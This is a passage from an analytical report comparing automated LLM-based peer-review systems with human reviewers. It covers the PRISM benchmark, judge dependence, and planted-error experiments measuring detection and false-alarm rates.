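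However, the systems did not all run on the same model. TreeReview needs no training, so the researchers could run it on several models, including the large Qwen3.5-397B. For DeepReview, they trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on their own, smaller set of papers. The results therefore apply to DeepReview's training method, not to the published DeepReviewer-14B. The researchers also limited the comparison to evidence within the paper under review, which excluded the literature search that distinguishes DeepReview from most other systems.

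Five experienced conference reviewers then made blind comparisons on 50 papers. They judged each pair of reviews on actionability (does it tell the authors what to do?), grounding (does it identify the part of the paper at fault?), technical depth and verifiability. The researchers converted the choices into ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons:

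| System and underlying model | Actionability | Grounding | Technical depth | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer, trained Qwen3-8B | 1127 | 1272 | 1208 | 1149 |
| TreeReview, Qwen3.5-397B | 1015 | 1118 | 1010 | 1158 |
| DeepReview, retrained Qwen3-8B | 1015 | 893 | 951 | 940 |
| CycleReviewer, retrained Qwen3-8B | 908 | 760 | 817 | 786 |

Despite its small model, ProReviewer came first on three qualities and was nearly level with TreeReview on verifiability. But the table doesn't show whether TreeReview's design is better than DeepReview's, because TreeReview's underlying model was about 50 times larger. The researchers also added TreeReview in a later round and compared it only with ProReviewer, not with DeepReview, so TreeReview's ratings are uncertain by about 100 points in either direction.

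The LLM judges' scores for TreeReview and DeepReview on the same Qwen3-8B model are a fairer test of the designs. DeepReview scored higher for actionability (0.35 to 0.16) and TreeReview for grounding (0.39 to 0.22). These differences are consistent with the designs, since DeepReview's training emphasises suggestions and TreeReview answers narrow questions from particular passages. In the human comparison, DeepReview matched TreeReview's actionability rating despite using a much smaller model, which also suggests that its training helps with suggestions.

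ProReviewer had an advantage of its own, because its training reward included an LLM judge's scores for technical depth and grounding, two of the four qualities in the test. Its leads were generally largest on these two. The reward doesn't explain everything, though. A version of ReviewRL that the researchers trained on the same model with the same rewards averaged 0.49 from the LLM judges, compared with 0.57 for ProReviewer. Human evaluators also preferred ProReviewer, which shows that it did more than exploit one judge's habits.

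The evaluators agreed with one another fairly well on grounding (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on actionability (0.44). None of the four qualities covers whether a criticism is correct.

ProReviewer's developers also ran a separate test on an existing set of papers with deliberately inserted logical errors. ProReviewer, which people preferred on most qualities, identified only 27% of the errors, compared with 19% for TreeReview and 5% for DeepReview on the same models as in the table.

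## How the systems' criticisms compare with those of human reviewers

Most developers' tests treat human reviews as the correct answers, so they can't measure how good those reviews are. Loc and colleagues built PRISM, a benchmark that scores human and automated reviews by the same procedure. They took 200 papers each from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 and had Reviewer2, TreeReview, DeepReview, CycleReviewer and SEA-E each review every paper. An LLM judge then split these 3,000 reviews and the human ones into individual statements and labelled them. The researchers calculated scores from the labels, so the judge didn't have to give any review an overall mark.

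### How PRISM scores a review

To score flaws, the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models) collects the criticisms from all the reviews of a paper and merges those that make the same point. It then checks each one against the paper, without being shown who raised it or how many reviewers did. A valid flaw counts as critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims, and as minor if rewriting the text would be enough. PRISM uses the pool of valid flaws as the list of real flaws when it calculates recall.

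Suppose the pool for a paper has ten critical flaws. An automated review raises six of them, including four that nobody else noticed, and a human review raises three. Recall is 60% for the automated review and 30% for the human review.

This definition of "critical" is broad. Loc and colleagues give an example of a pool with three critical flaws: a gap in a proof, a missing comparison with a known method, and a missing test of one design choice. All three count equally, although the gap could invalidate the paper's main claim and the other two may only mean more work for the authors.

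PRISM also measures whether a review puts its most serious criticisms first. A flaw in position *p* contributes *w*/log₂(*p* + 1), where *w* is 2 for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor one. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order. Human reviews and all five systems score about 0.97. But even the worst order of two critical and two minor flaws would score 0.83, so the measure leaves little room to distinguish reviewers. Loc and colleagues draw no conclusions from the measure's rankings.

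Depth of analysis depends on how often a review supports its claims, and with what. The judge separates claims from premises, the statements that support them. It gives each premise 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to something in the paper and 2 if it refers to outside work. With *R* as the share of statements that are premises and *S* as their average grounding on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{Depth}=\frac{2RS}{R+S}$$

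A review with one claim and three premises, where the premises are graded 0, 1 and 2, has *R* = 0.75, *S* = 0.5 and a depth of 0.6. A premise gets a higher grade for referring to outside work, even when the reference supports no argument. In one case study, a human reviewer's sentence "The model achieves top performance on the MTEB benchmark" got a 2, although it only repeats the paper's main result.

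For novelty, the judge picks out statements about how new the work is and compares them with earlier papers found through Semantic Scholar. It scores each statement from −2 (contradicted) to +2 (supported). For constructiveness, it rates every comment from 0 to 2 on actionability, specificity, justification, proposed solution and tone.

### The results and their two versions

These are averages over the three conferences:

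| Reviewer | Critical flaws raised | Minor flaws raised | Depth | Novelty support | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 31% | 25% | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Reviewer2 | 64% | 47% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DeepReview | 35% | 23% | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| TreeReview | 25% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| CycleReviewer | 22% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| SEA-E | 20% | 21% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

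Reviewer2 raises the most flaws, and DeepReview is the most constructive. The human reviews have the greatest depth, but their lead over CycleReviewer and DeepReview is not statistically significant.

An earlier version of the paper has somewhat different figures. It covered 1,000 papers, including 400 from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that Loc and colleagues later dropped to reduce the chance that the systems had been trained on them. DeepReview's training data came from both years, and CycleReviewer's came from 2024. Dropping them raised Reviewer2's recall of critical flaws from 59% to 64% and lowered that of human reviews from 34% to 31%. The project page from VinUniversity, where most of the team works, gave the older figures in July 2026.

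The share of SEA-E's statements that concern novelty fell from 21% to 6%. The change of papers is unlikely to be the only cause, so the labelling probably changed as well. For the dropped papers alone to explain the fall, about 45% of SEA-E's statements on them would have had to be about novelty.

Scores for single reviews are also noisy. When Loc and colleagues reran the same prompts on 30 papers, the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.68 for critical recall and only 0.24 for novelty. Averages over 600 papers are much steadier, but a developer couldn't rely on PRISM to judge one review.

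### The models behind the names

Some of the systems in the table differ a good deal from the ones their developers published:

| Name in PRISM | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | Its prompt templates on a general Qwen model with 14 billion parameters |
| TreeReview | Its procedure on Qwen3-14B |
| DeepReview | The published DeepReviewer-14B, with literature search |
| CycleReviewer | A published version with 8 billion parameters |
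| SEA-E | The published model |

The substitution for Reviewer2 matters most. Its two fine-tuned models wrote poor reviews in early trials, so Loc and colleagues replaced both with a Qwen model that had no training in reviewing. This removed the training that defined Reviewer2 and left a general model with a two-step prompt. The 64% is the result for this version, and the original Reviewer2 would presumably have done much worse.

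CycleReviewer was at a disadvantage because the version tested is far smaller than the 123-billion-parameter model that its developers used as a reward model. It could also write at most 3,000 tokens per review, while the other systems could write 7,000 or 8,000. This left less room to point out flaws in a paper, which may explain part of CycleReviewer's low recall.

The fairest comparison of designs is between Reviewer2 and TreeReview, because both ran on Qwen models of about the same size. Some doubt remains, because the paper calls Reviewer2's model Qwen-3.5-14B and still contains the researchers' editing note to confirm both model names.

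### What the criticisms are about

TreeReview devotes 26% of its statements to clarity, presentation and reproducibility, compared with 9% for human reviews. The other systems range from 7% (DeepReview) to 14% (CycleReviewer). Reviewer2 uses a similar Qwen model but has a share of only 8%, so TreeReview's high share is more likely to come from its design, which can include as many questions about clarity as about methods, than from its underlying model.

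Other evidence suggests that language models don't focus on presentation when not instructed to. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models on 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers and found that they raised clarity problems less often than human reviewers did.

Loc and colleagues describe TreeReview's excess as attention to formatting, but their category also includes complaints about reproducibility. In their example, a paper connects images to a language model through a single trained layer, a design so simple that human reviewers devoted only 2% of their supporting statements to clarity. Two of TreeReview's seven supporting statements complained about reproducibility without identifying anything missing. These were stock requests for more detail, which an author can't act on.

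TreeReview shows the same tendency. It catches more minor flaws than a human review does but fewer critical ones, and 40% of the valid minor flaws it identifies concern presentation, compared with 27% for human reviewers.

Human reviewers and language models also differ in how often they raise certain technical weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 papers from ICLR 2026, using the same single prompt and no web search. The researchers grouped the weaknesses in the human and model reviews into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. Many themes appeared in both, but missing comparisons with other methods came up more often in the model reviews, and computing costs came up more often in the human reviews.

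This grouping shows what reviewers mention, but not whether they are right. Reviewers can easily criticize almost any paper for a missing comparison, because there is nearly always another method it could have included. Whether the omission matters depends on what the paper claims.

*Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin et al., 2025) found that language models' criticisms of papers concentrated on technical validity and addressed novelty much less than human experts' criticisms did. In PRISM's current figures, four of the five systems also address novelty less than human reviews do (6–9% of statements, compared with 11%), while the fifth, TreeReview, addresses it more (13%). But these shares changed greatly between the two versions of PRISM, so they add little support to the finding.

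### Does Reviewer2 really find twice as many critical flaws?

In PRISM, Reviewer2 raises 64% of the pooled critical flaws, while a human review raises 31%. Loc and colleagues call Reviewer2 a high-volume flaw scanner. For several reasons, its real advantage over human reviewing is probably smaller than this difference.

The human figure is for an individual review, but a conference usually gets about four reviews of each paper. These reviews overlap little: 84% of the flaws that humans contributed to the pool were each raised by only one person. A panel therefore catches many more flaws than any one of its members. In the two case studies where Loc and colleagues count flaws, Reviewer2 only equals the panel. On one paper, Reviewer2 raised 11 of the 20 valid flaws, and so did the three human reviewers combined. On the other, Reviewer2 raised 14 of 28, as did the four human reviewers combined.

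The first of these papers proposes a method for training models to work on unfamiliar kinds of data. Only two of the 20 flaws appear on both lists. Reviewer2 pointed out that a derivation assumes the gradients of different parameters are independent, and questioned an approximation behind a theoretical bound. The human reviewers noticed that the paper claims the model learns features common to all kinds of data but never measures this directly. They also pointed out that one central statement is a conjecture, not a theorem. An area chair would want all four points, so the case better supports using both kinds of review than preferring either.

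It also casts doubt on the severity labels. The judge marked all 20 flaws as minor, but if the theoretical bound needs a revised proof, the objection to it should be critical under PRISM's definition.

#### How the pool rewards long lists

The pool of flaws used to score a system is formed partly from the system's own criticisms. In the earlier example, the automated review raised six of the ten critical flaws in the pool and the human review raised three. Four of the ten were in the pool only because the automated review raised them. Without those four, the automated review would have raised two of six flaws (33%) and the human review three of six (50%), so the human review would have scored higher.

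Leaving out the four flaws would be unfair if they are real, because finding what others missed is a large part of a reviewer's value. But including them is fair only if the judge reliably rejects bad criticisms, and it accepted 94% of the flaws that only one reviewer had raised. Experts who checked its decisions found that it rejected too few flaws, especially generic ones. Using the experts' verdicts instead of the judge's shifted recall in favour of the human reviews, though Reviewer2 remained the best of the systems.

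The second case study shows what kind of criticism is easily judged valid. The paper trains a language model to formulate problems in operations research, such as scheduling. Five of Reviewer2's 14 valid flaws concern the limits of the method's use, compared with two of the human reviewers' 14. Reviewer2 objected, for example, that the paper includes no tests on problems with thousands of variables and doesn't show that the method works on nonlinear problems. Both objections are true, and the first may be important. But no paper tests everything, so a system can make true statements of this kind almost endlessly, and each one can add to both the pool and the system's score.

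#### How much depends on the judge

Loc and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 150 papers with two other judges. These are the shares of critical flaws raised:

| Judge | Human review | Reviewer2 | DeepReview | TreeReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31% | 61% | 33% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 37% | 43% | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32% | 45% | 28% | 13% |

Reviewer2 leads under every judge, but its advantage over a human review shrinks from about 30 percentage points with Gemini as the judge to 13 with GPT and 5 with Claude. DeepReview is level with human reviews under Gemini and below them under GPT and Claude. TreeReview's recall falls by more than half.

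The researchers measure agreement between the three judges with a coefficient that equals 1 when all three rank the five systems identically. It is 0.96 for minor flaws, 0.87 for critical flaws, 0.82 for constructiveness, 0.80 for novelty, 0.78 for depth and 0.61 for the order of criticisms. Agreement on flaws is fairly high, but the coefficient covers only the systems' ranks, so it doesn't reflect how heavily the gap between Reviewer2 and a human review depends on the judge.

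Reviewer2's low score for depth from Gemini is even less reliable. GPT-5.6-Sol ranked it first of the five systems, and it also ranked first based on the experts' labels. Reviewer2 writes numbered points, each with a heading followed by evidence. Gemini and the experts split these points into statements differently, so the layout may explain part of the low score.

### One plain prompt

Loc and colleagues also gave two general models a single prompt asking for a standard conference review, with no tools and no revision. On the same 60 papers, the results were as follows:

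| Reviewer | Critical flaws raised | Minor flaws raised | Depth | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plain prompt | 69% | 53% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, plain prompt | 56% | 39% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Reviewer2 | 73% | 45% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| DeepReview | 26% | 26% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Human review | 37% | 27% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

DeepSeek raised far more flaws of both kinds than TreeReview, DeepReview, CycleReviewer or SEA-E. It raised slightly fewer critical flaws than Reviewer2, but the gap was under five points and could easily be due to chance with only 60 papers. It also matched DeepReview on constructiveness, where DeepReview's special training had seemed to help most.

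This is strong evidence that high recall doesn't require a specialised design. The low recall of SEA-E, CycleReviewer and TreeReview reflects their small or older models more than the limits of automated reviewers in late 2026. The two-step prompt may still help a weak model, since Reviewer2 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen did better than a plain prompt on a Qwen nearly twice that size. Nobody has yet reported PRISM results for Reviewer2's or TreeReview's procedure on DeepSeek, and a developer would need that comparison to choose between them.

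The same doubts about lenient judging and long lists apply to the plain prompts. DeepSeek also put its criticisms in a slightly worse order than any other reviewer, though the differences on that measure are tiny.

### Invalid flaws

The judge rejected about 16% of the flaws CycleReviewer raised as invalid, the highest rate of the five systems. In the first version of the paper, the figure was 18.5%, compared with about 3.3% for Reviewer2. The true rates are probably higher for every reviewer, because the judge seldom rejects a criticism.

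The invalid flaws Reviewer2 reports can still be plain mistakes. In its review of the training-method paper, it objected that the paper didn't adequately explain how much computing the method needs, although the paper reports training times for both its own method and a standard one. It also asked for visualisations that the paper already contains.

The first version of the paper also reported that no reviewer, human or machine, had invented a critical flaw. This result can't show whether automated reviewers falsely report serious errors, because the judge is instructed to assign a severity only to valid flaws. An invented error in a proof would therefore never be labeled "critical".

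### Explaining problems and proposing fixes

The constructiveness score hides large differences between its parts. Each column below has a maximum of 2:

| Reviewer | Actionability | Specificity | Justification | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1.03 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| DeepReview | 1.42 | 1.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Reviewer2 | 1.23 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| CycleReviewer | 1.34 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
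| TreeReview | 1.05 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| SEA-E | 0.82 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Reviewer2 gives the most reasons for its comments and the fewest solutions. About 5% of its comments contain an explicit fix, compared with 10% for human reviews and nearly 29% for DeepReview. Its comments usually indicate in general terms what to improve. An author might learn that the theory needs support, for example, but not what kind would be enough.

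Part of this difference arises because the judge rates every point in a review, including summaries and praise, which don't call for a fix. Much of a Reviewer2 review can be summary. In one case study, 39 of its 46 statements were unsupported claims that mostly retold the paper section by section. A review like this gets a low average for solutions even if it proposes a fix for each real criticism.

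CycleReviewer's comments nearly always name a particular part of the paper and include a request, but seldom a reason for it. Loc and colleagues compare this to working through a checklist.

DeepReview's lead in constructiveness is one of PRISM's firmer findings, since all three judges ranked it first among the five systems. But a suggestion can earn full marks without being worth following. In a review of a paper on improving the colours of photographs, DeepReview wrote, "Include comprehensive ablation studies by systematically removing or modifying components". A judge gave this the maximum score for both actionability and solution, although the same sentence would suit thousands of machine learning papers.

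A human reviewer of the same paper worried that the method gives nearly the same result every time, which leaves users little control over the style. This comment scored 0 for solution. The limitation is particular to this method, and there may be no simple remedy. A reviewer who raises only problems with an obvious fix would score well on this measure, but the most serious problems in a paper often have no obvious fix.

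### Calling work novel

SEA-E's reviews describe the work as novel in 83% of their statements about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for DeepReview, which is often undecided. SEA-E also has the highest novelty score in PRISM, but this means only that PRISM's judge found support for what SEA-E wrote. VinUniversity recommends SEA-E for checking novelty against the literature, which is poor advice because SEA-E can't search the literature.

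That support can be very weak. In a worked example from Loc and colleagues, one human reviewer calls a paper's two techniques incremental and another calls them novel. The judge compares each claim with the same three retrieved papers and scores both 0.67 on the scale from −2 to +2, although the claims contradict each other. It counts one retrieved paper as support for novelty because that paper presents a novel framework of its own, which has no bearing on whether the reviewed paper is new.

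The measure can also give useful suspicions low scores. A human reviewer of a paper on generating images from text warned that the training data probably overlapped with the test set, which could invalidate the results. The search for related papers couldn't confirm this, so the claim scored slightly below zero, while SEA-E's claim that the paper's dataset was "well-designed" got the maximum score.

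Loc and colleagues audited this part of PRISM themselves and found it the weakest. Only 42% of the statements the judge extracted were about novelty, and the retrieved papers were sufficient to assess only 17% of the claims. For more than half of the reviews, the retrieved papers included the paper under review, so the judge could use that paper's own abstract to confirm a reviewer's praise. When the researchers removed statements that weren't about novelty, the gaps between the systems and human reviewers roughly halved and the ranking changed.

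The finding that SEA-E tends to call work novel is more credible than its high score, because the finding doesn't depend on the retrieved papers. That tendency is a reason for a conference not to use SEA-E for this task.

### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

Loc and colleagues compared each reviewer's scores on the 404 accepted papers with those on the 196 rejected ones. The share of pooled critical flaws that human reviews raised was 4.9 percentage points lower on accepted papers, and the share of minor flaws was 1.8 points lower. Human reviews also had higher novelty scores on accepted papers. The five systems showed no statistically significant difference on any of these measures. The researchers conclude that human reviewers adjust their criticism to a paper's quality, while the systems apply much the same scrutiny to every paper.

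The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. Reviewer2's share of critical flaws was 5.8 points lower on accepted papers, a larger difference than for human reviewers. The difference was not statistically significant because Reviewer2's scores vary about twice as much from paper to paper. The human scores are probably steadier because they combine several reviews. The other four systems support the contrast better, since their differences were close to zero or in the wrong direction.

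Human reviews also have an advantage over the systems' reviews, because they helped determine which papers were accepted. An area chair who reads three serious objections is likely to reject the paper, whether or not the objections are right, so some link between human criticism and acceptance is guaranteed.

The finding also concerns only the content of the reviews, not their ratings. Ratings from recent models do track acceptance. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez took 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which 100 were accepted as orals (talks), 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were rejected, and matched the three groups by topic. GPT-5.4 and Claude both gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6.

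The published test statistics allow a more precise comparison, although they don't fit the stated sample. They count the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper has the higher rating, with ties counting half. From 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers there would be 20,000 pairs, but the counts and significance levels fit only about 5,000, as 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers would give. On that reading, the accepted paper comes out ahead in these shares of pairs:

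| Source of the ratings | Accepted paper rated higher |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average rating) | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% |

The human figure is almost the same as the 93% that Huang's model achieved on a much larger set of ICLR papers, which makes this reading more plausible. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' ratings help predict a conference's decisions. But the task was easier than usual because half of the accepted papers in the sample were orals, and orals made up only about 4% of the papers ICLR accepted.

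Gemini was not only more generous than the other two models but also worse at separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

None of the models rated orals reliably above posters, while the median human rating was 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez point out that the choice of orals also reflects discussion, limited places and the conference's own criteria, so the models may be missing something other than scientific quality. The comparison also favours the human reviewers because their ratings are averaged, so they can show a difference of half a point. Each model gave a paper a single rating from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and none ever used 0 or 10. Averaging several reviews from the same model might reveal some of the difference between orals and posters, unless the model makes the same error every time.

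## Experiments that alter papers to test the reviewer

Nobody has a complete list of a real paper's flaws, so some researchers change only one thing in a paper and compare the reviews of the two versions. The review should become more critical if the change breaks an argument, but its assessment of the science should stay the same if the change affects only the wording.

Such an experiment also needs two controls. The first is to make harmless changes to the same paper and measure how much the review changes. A language model may write a noticeably different review after any change to its input, so a lower score after a planted error may be due to chance. The second is to count false alarms, because a system that objects to everything will catch most planted errors. Few published experiments include both.

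### Broken reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether reviewers notice when a paper's evidence no longer supports its claims. They used 133 accepted papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and two language-processing conferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made up to three faulty versions of each paper, altering one of the following in each:

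- A finding, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or by removing a condition.
- A conclusion, by adding a result that the experiments didn't produce. In one paper, a 5% gain in accuracy became a 5% gain plus "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- A result, by weakening or reversing it so that the conclusion no longer follows. In one paper, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

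This produced 391 faulty versions. Another model made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, small language errors or relocated tables. Annotators who checked a sample judged that about 90% of the faulty edits damaged the paper's soundness, though they agreed only weakly on this.

Twelve set-ups then reviewed the papers. They included Reviewer2, TreeReview and DeepReviewer, and the rest were plain prompts given to models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. For each review, Dycke and Gurevych measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the score. No set-up reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of the three measures.

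They summarised the size of the reaction as

$$z=\frac{|E_{\text{faulty}}-E_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

*E* is the average change from the review of the original paper, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. For example, *z* is 0.1 if harmless edits leave the average score unchanged with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and broken reasoning lowers the average score by 0.05 points. Averaged over the three measures, Reviewer2 had the highest *z*, 0.13, and the others ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With this many versions, chance would give about 0.05. A simulated reviewer that always reported the fault and lowered its score reached 1.70, so the method can detect a clear reaction.

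These results are strong evidence that the systems do not detect faults often. A system that noticed one fault in five and reacted as strongly as the simulated reviewer would have had a *z* of about 0.34. But if a system sometimes mentioned a fault and left the rest of its review much the same, this test would probably not detect the change.

The inserted-error test in *ProReviewer* used 115 of these papers and counted such mentions. The detection rates were 27% for ProReviewer, 5% for DeepReview and 2% for CycleReviewer, all with the same 8-billion-parameter model, so model size alone can't explain the older systems' low rates. ProReviewer also recorded some errors in its log but left them out of the review, so choosing better what to report would raise its detection rate. The test didn't count false alarms.

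### Inserted limitations

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, planted the kinds of weaknesses that reviewers often raise. Their benchmark, LimitGen, contains 1,000 altered versions of 500 language-processing papers. GPT-4o made the changes, and people checked them. The 11 kinds of weakness include unsuitable methods, too few datasets, missing comparisons and inaccurate descriptions of earlier work.

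The researchers told each system which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design. A system succeeded if one of its three main criticisms named the right kind of weakness. This is easier than ordinary reviewing, where nobody indicates where to look. GPT-4o counted the successes in the full set, and human experts counted them in a sample of 100:

| Reviewer | GPT-4o's count | GPT-4o's count, with literature search | Experts' count | Experts' count, with literature search |
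|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 64% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 53% | 38% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 48% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47% | 48% | 32% | 35% |
| MARG on GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 78% | 55% | 73% |
| Human | 86% | – | 82% | – |

For the literature search, a program retrieved related papers from Semantic Scholar, selected the five most relevant and extracted their methods, experiments and results. Like ScholarPeer's baseline scout, this search can find datasets and comparisons missing from the paper under review.

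The benefit depended heavily on the system. GPT-4o and MARG gained 16 to 18 percentage points in the experts' count, while the two open models gained 4 or 5, a difference too small to be sure of with 100 examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that systems that reason better make more use of what they retrieve. MARG's lead over plain GPT-4o-mini shows that its design helped, but MARG also made more comments.

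Xu and colleagues didn't count false alarms on the altered papers, but they had experts rate the soundness of criticisms of real ICLR 2025 submissions on a 1-to-5 scale. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 2.84 to 3.97 with the literature search, so the search seems to have improved the quality of its criticisms as well as its recall.

### Contradictions within a paper

Reviewers can detect some planted errors without outside knowledge, because another part of the paper contradicts them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 such errors into 55 ICLR 2026 submissions. Some changed a number in the abstract so it no longer matched the results, some reversed a conclusion or trend, and others misdescribed a figure. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open models that can process both images and text.

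Together, the models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, but neither model found any of the reversed trends.

Supplying the figures made detection worse. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral-Large's from 18% to 14%. Neither model reliably checked a false description against the figure. When Alharbi supplied only the text, with instructions to write "not assessable" for the figures, half of the reviews described figures anyway. These descriptions are clearly invented, but the study doesn't give a general false-alarm rate.

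Alharbi also had the models score 165 unaltered papers. Human reviewers had given clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models scored every group higher than the human reviewers had and barely distinguished between the groups, with averages between 7.0 and 7.2.

These are poor results, but both models were well behind the leading ones by the time of the study. A stronger model did much better in *Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026). They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences, one in each altered copy. To grade the contradictions by severity, they had a language model draw a graph linking each paper's main claims to the supporting claims, evidence and details. A contradiction in a main claim has distance 0, and one in a statement that directly supports a main claim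 has distance 1.

Their own system, Multi-Layered Review, runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It outlines the paper, reads it again in detail and then writes a review. It detected more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the best earlier system they tested. All the systems generally did worse as the distance grew, which suggests that they detect errors more often in central claims than in details.

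Each system got credit if any of its reviews of a paper mentioned the contradiction, and Multi-Layered Review wrote four reviews per paper. Even with only one review, it led by more than 20 percentage points on average. Part of that lead came from its model, because the earlier systems ran on OpenAI models. When Teo and colleagues switched one of those systems to Claude, its detection rate rose considerably but stayed well below Multi-Layered Review's. They also stopped shortening the papers for that system, so the new model may not explain all of the improvement.

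When Teo and colleagues tested their LLM judge on reviews of unaltered papers, it almost never marked a planted error as found. This shows that the judge rarely counts a detection that didn't happen, but it doesn't measure how often the reviewers raise false objections.

### Results with newer models

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both detection and false alarms with much newer models. They planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning papers posted in July 2026, after the models' training data ended. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general matters such as a mismatch between methods and results. They ranged from a typo or a wrong sign in a minor term to a reversed conclusion. The researchers compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with detailed instructions almost a thousand lines long:

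| Reviewer | Found with short prompt | Found with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
| Claude Code, using Opus 4.7 | 34% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |

Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and look up papers. The best result, 81%, is far above the rates in the older studies, though the errors differ too much for a direct comparison. Even the strongest systems missed more than a quarter of the subtle errors. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model, so a low score from a short prompt may be weak evidence of what the model can do.

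OpenReviewer, which is fine-tuned on human reviews, found only 1.7% of the errors, even though the papers came from the field it was trained on. This is probably partly because its underlying model is small and old, and partly because its training rewards imitating human reviews.

To count false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues examined the definite errors that each system reported in unaltered copies of the papers. With the short prompt, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 reports were clearly false (9%), compared with 9 of 69 (13%) with the detailed prompt. The rate rose although the number of false alarms fell, because the detailed prompt also led to fewer correct reports of general problems. An author who has to check every report might still prefer the shorter list from the detailed prompt.

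The three models had false-alarm rates of 11.5% to 22.7% with the detailed prompt, while Claude Code's rate stayed below 10%. Claude Code found about as many errors as Claude Opus 4.7 alone, so the tools seem to have improved precision more than recall. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematical objections to machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of objections to general matters in the two fields combined.

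The researchers' own system, Skepthical, uses several models, runs calculations and retrieves cited papers. It found 77% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to determine which mathematical objections were false, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher. On machine learning papers, its detection rate was no better than GPT-5.5's. On 15 astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that models can check many machine learning citations using what they learned in training, so retrieving the cited papers helps less in that field.

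Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a clearer benefit from a system's design. On 24 papers from eight fields, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of planted errors with a single prompt and 71.6% within OpenAIReview, a system that checks one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper. Most of the improvement was in detecting faulty claims, reasoning and experiments. The detection rate for small changes to equations rose only from 46% to 47%, perhaps because a summary of earlier sections seldom helps to reveal a wrong sign.

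Combining the reports of six models raised the total to 83.3%, but a combined list also contains every model's false alarms, which the experiment didn't count. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted down 283 comments, and an LLM judge classified 109 of these as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures don't give an overall false alarm rate.

Developers released stronger models later in 2026, so these figures probably understate what the best reviewers can now detect.

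### What planted errors can't show

A detection rate depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, began with errors so basic that the models quickly solved the benchmark. He then added harder ones, for a total of 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. In *FLAWS* (2025), every planted error undermines a key claim, and GPT-5 located 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. These rates are not estimates of the share of real errors that a reviewer would find.

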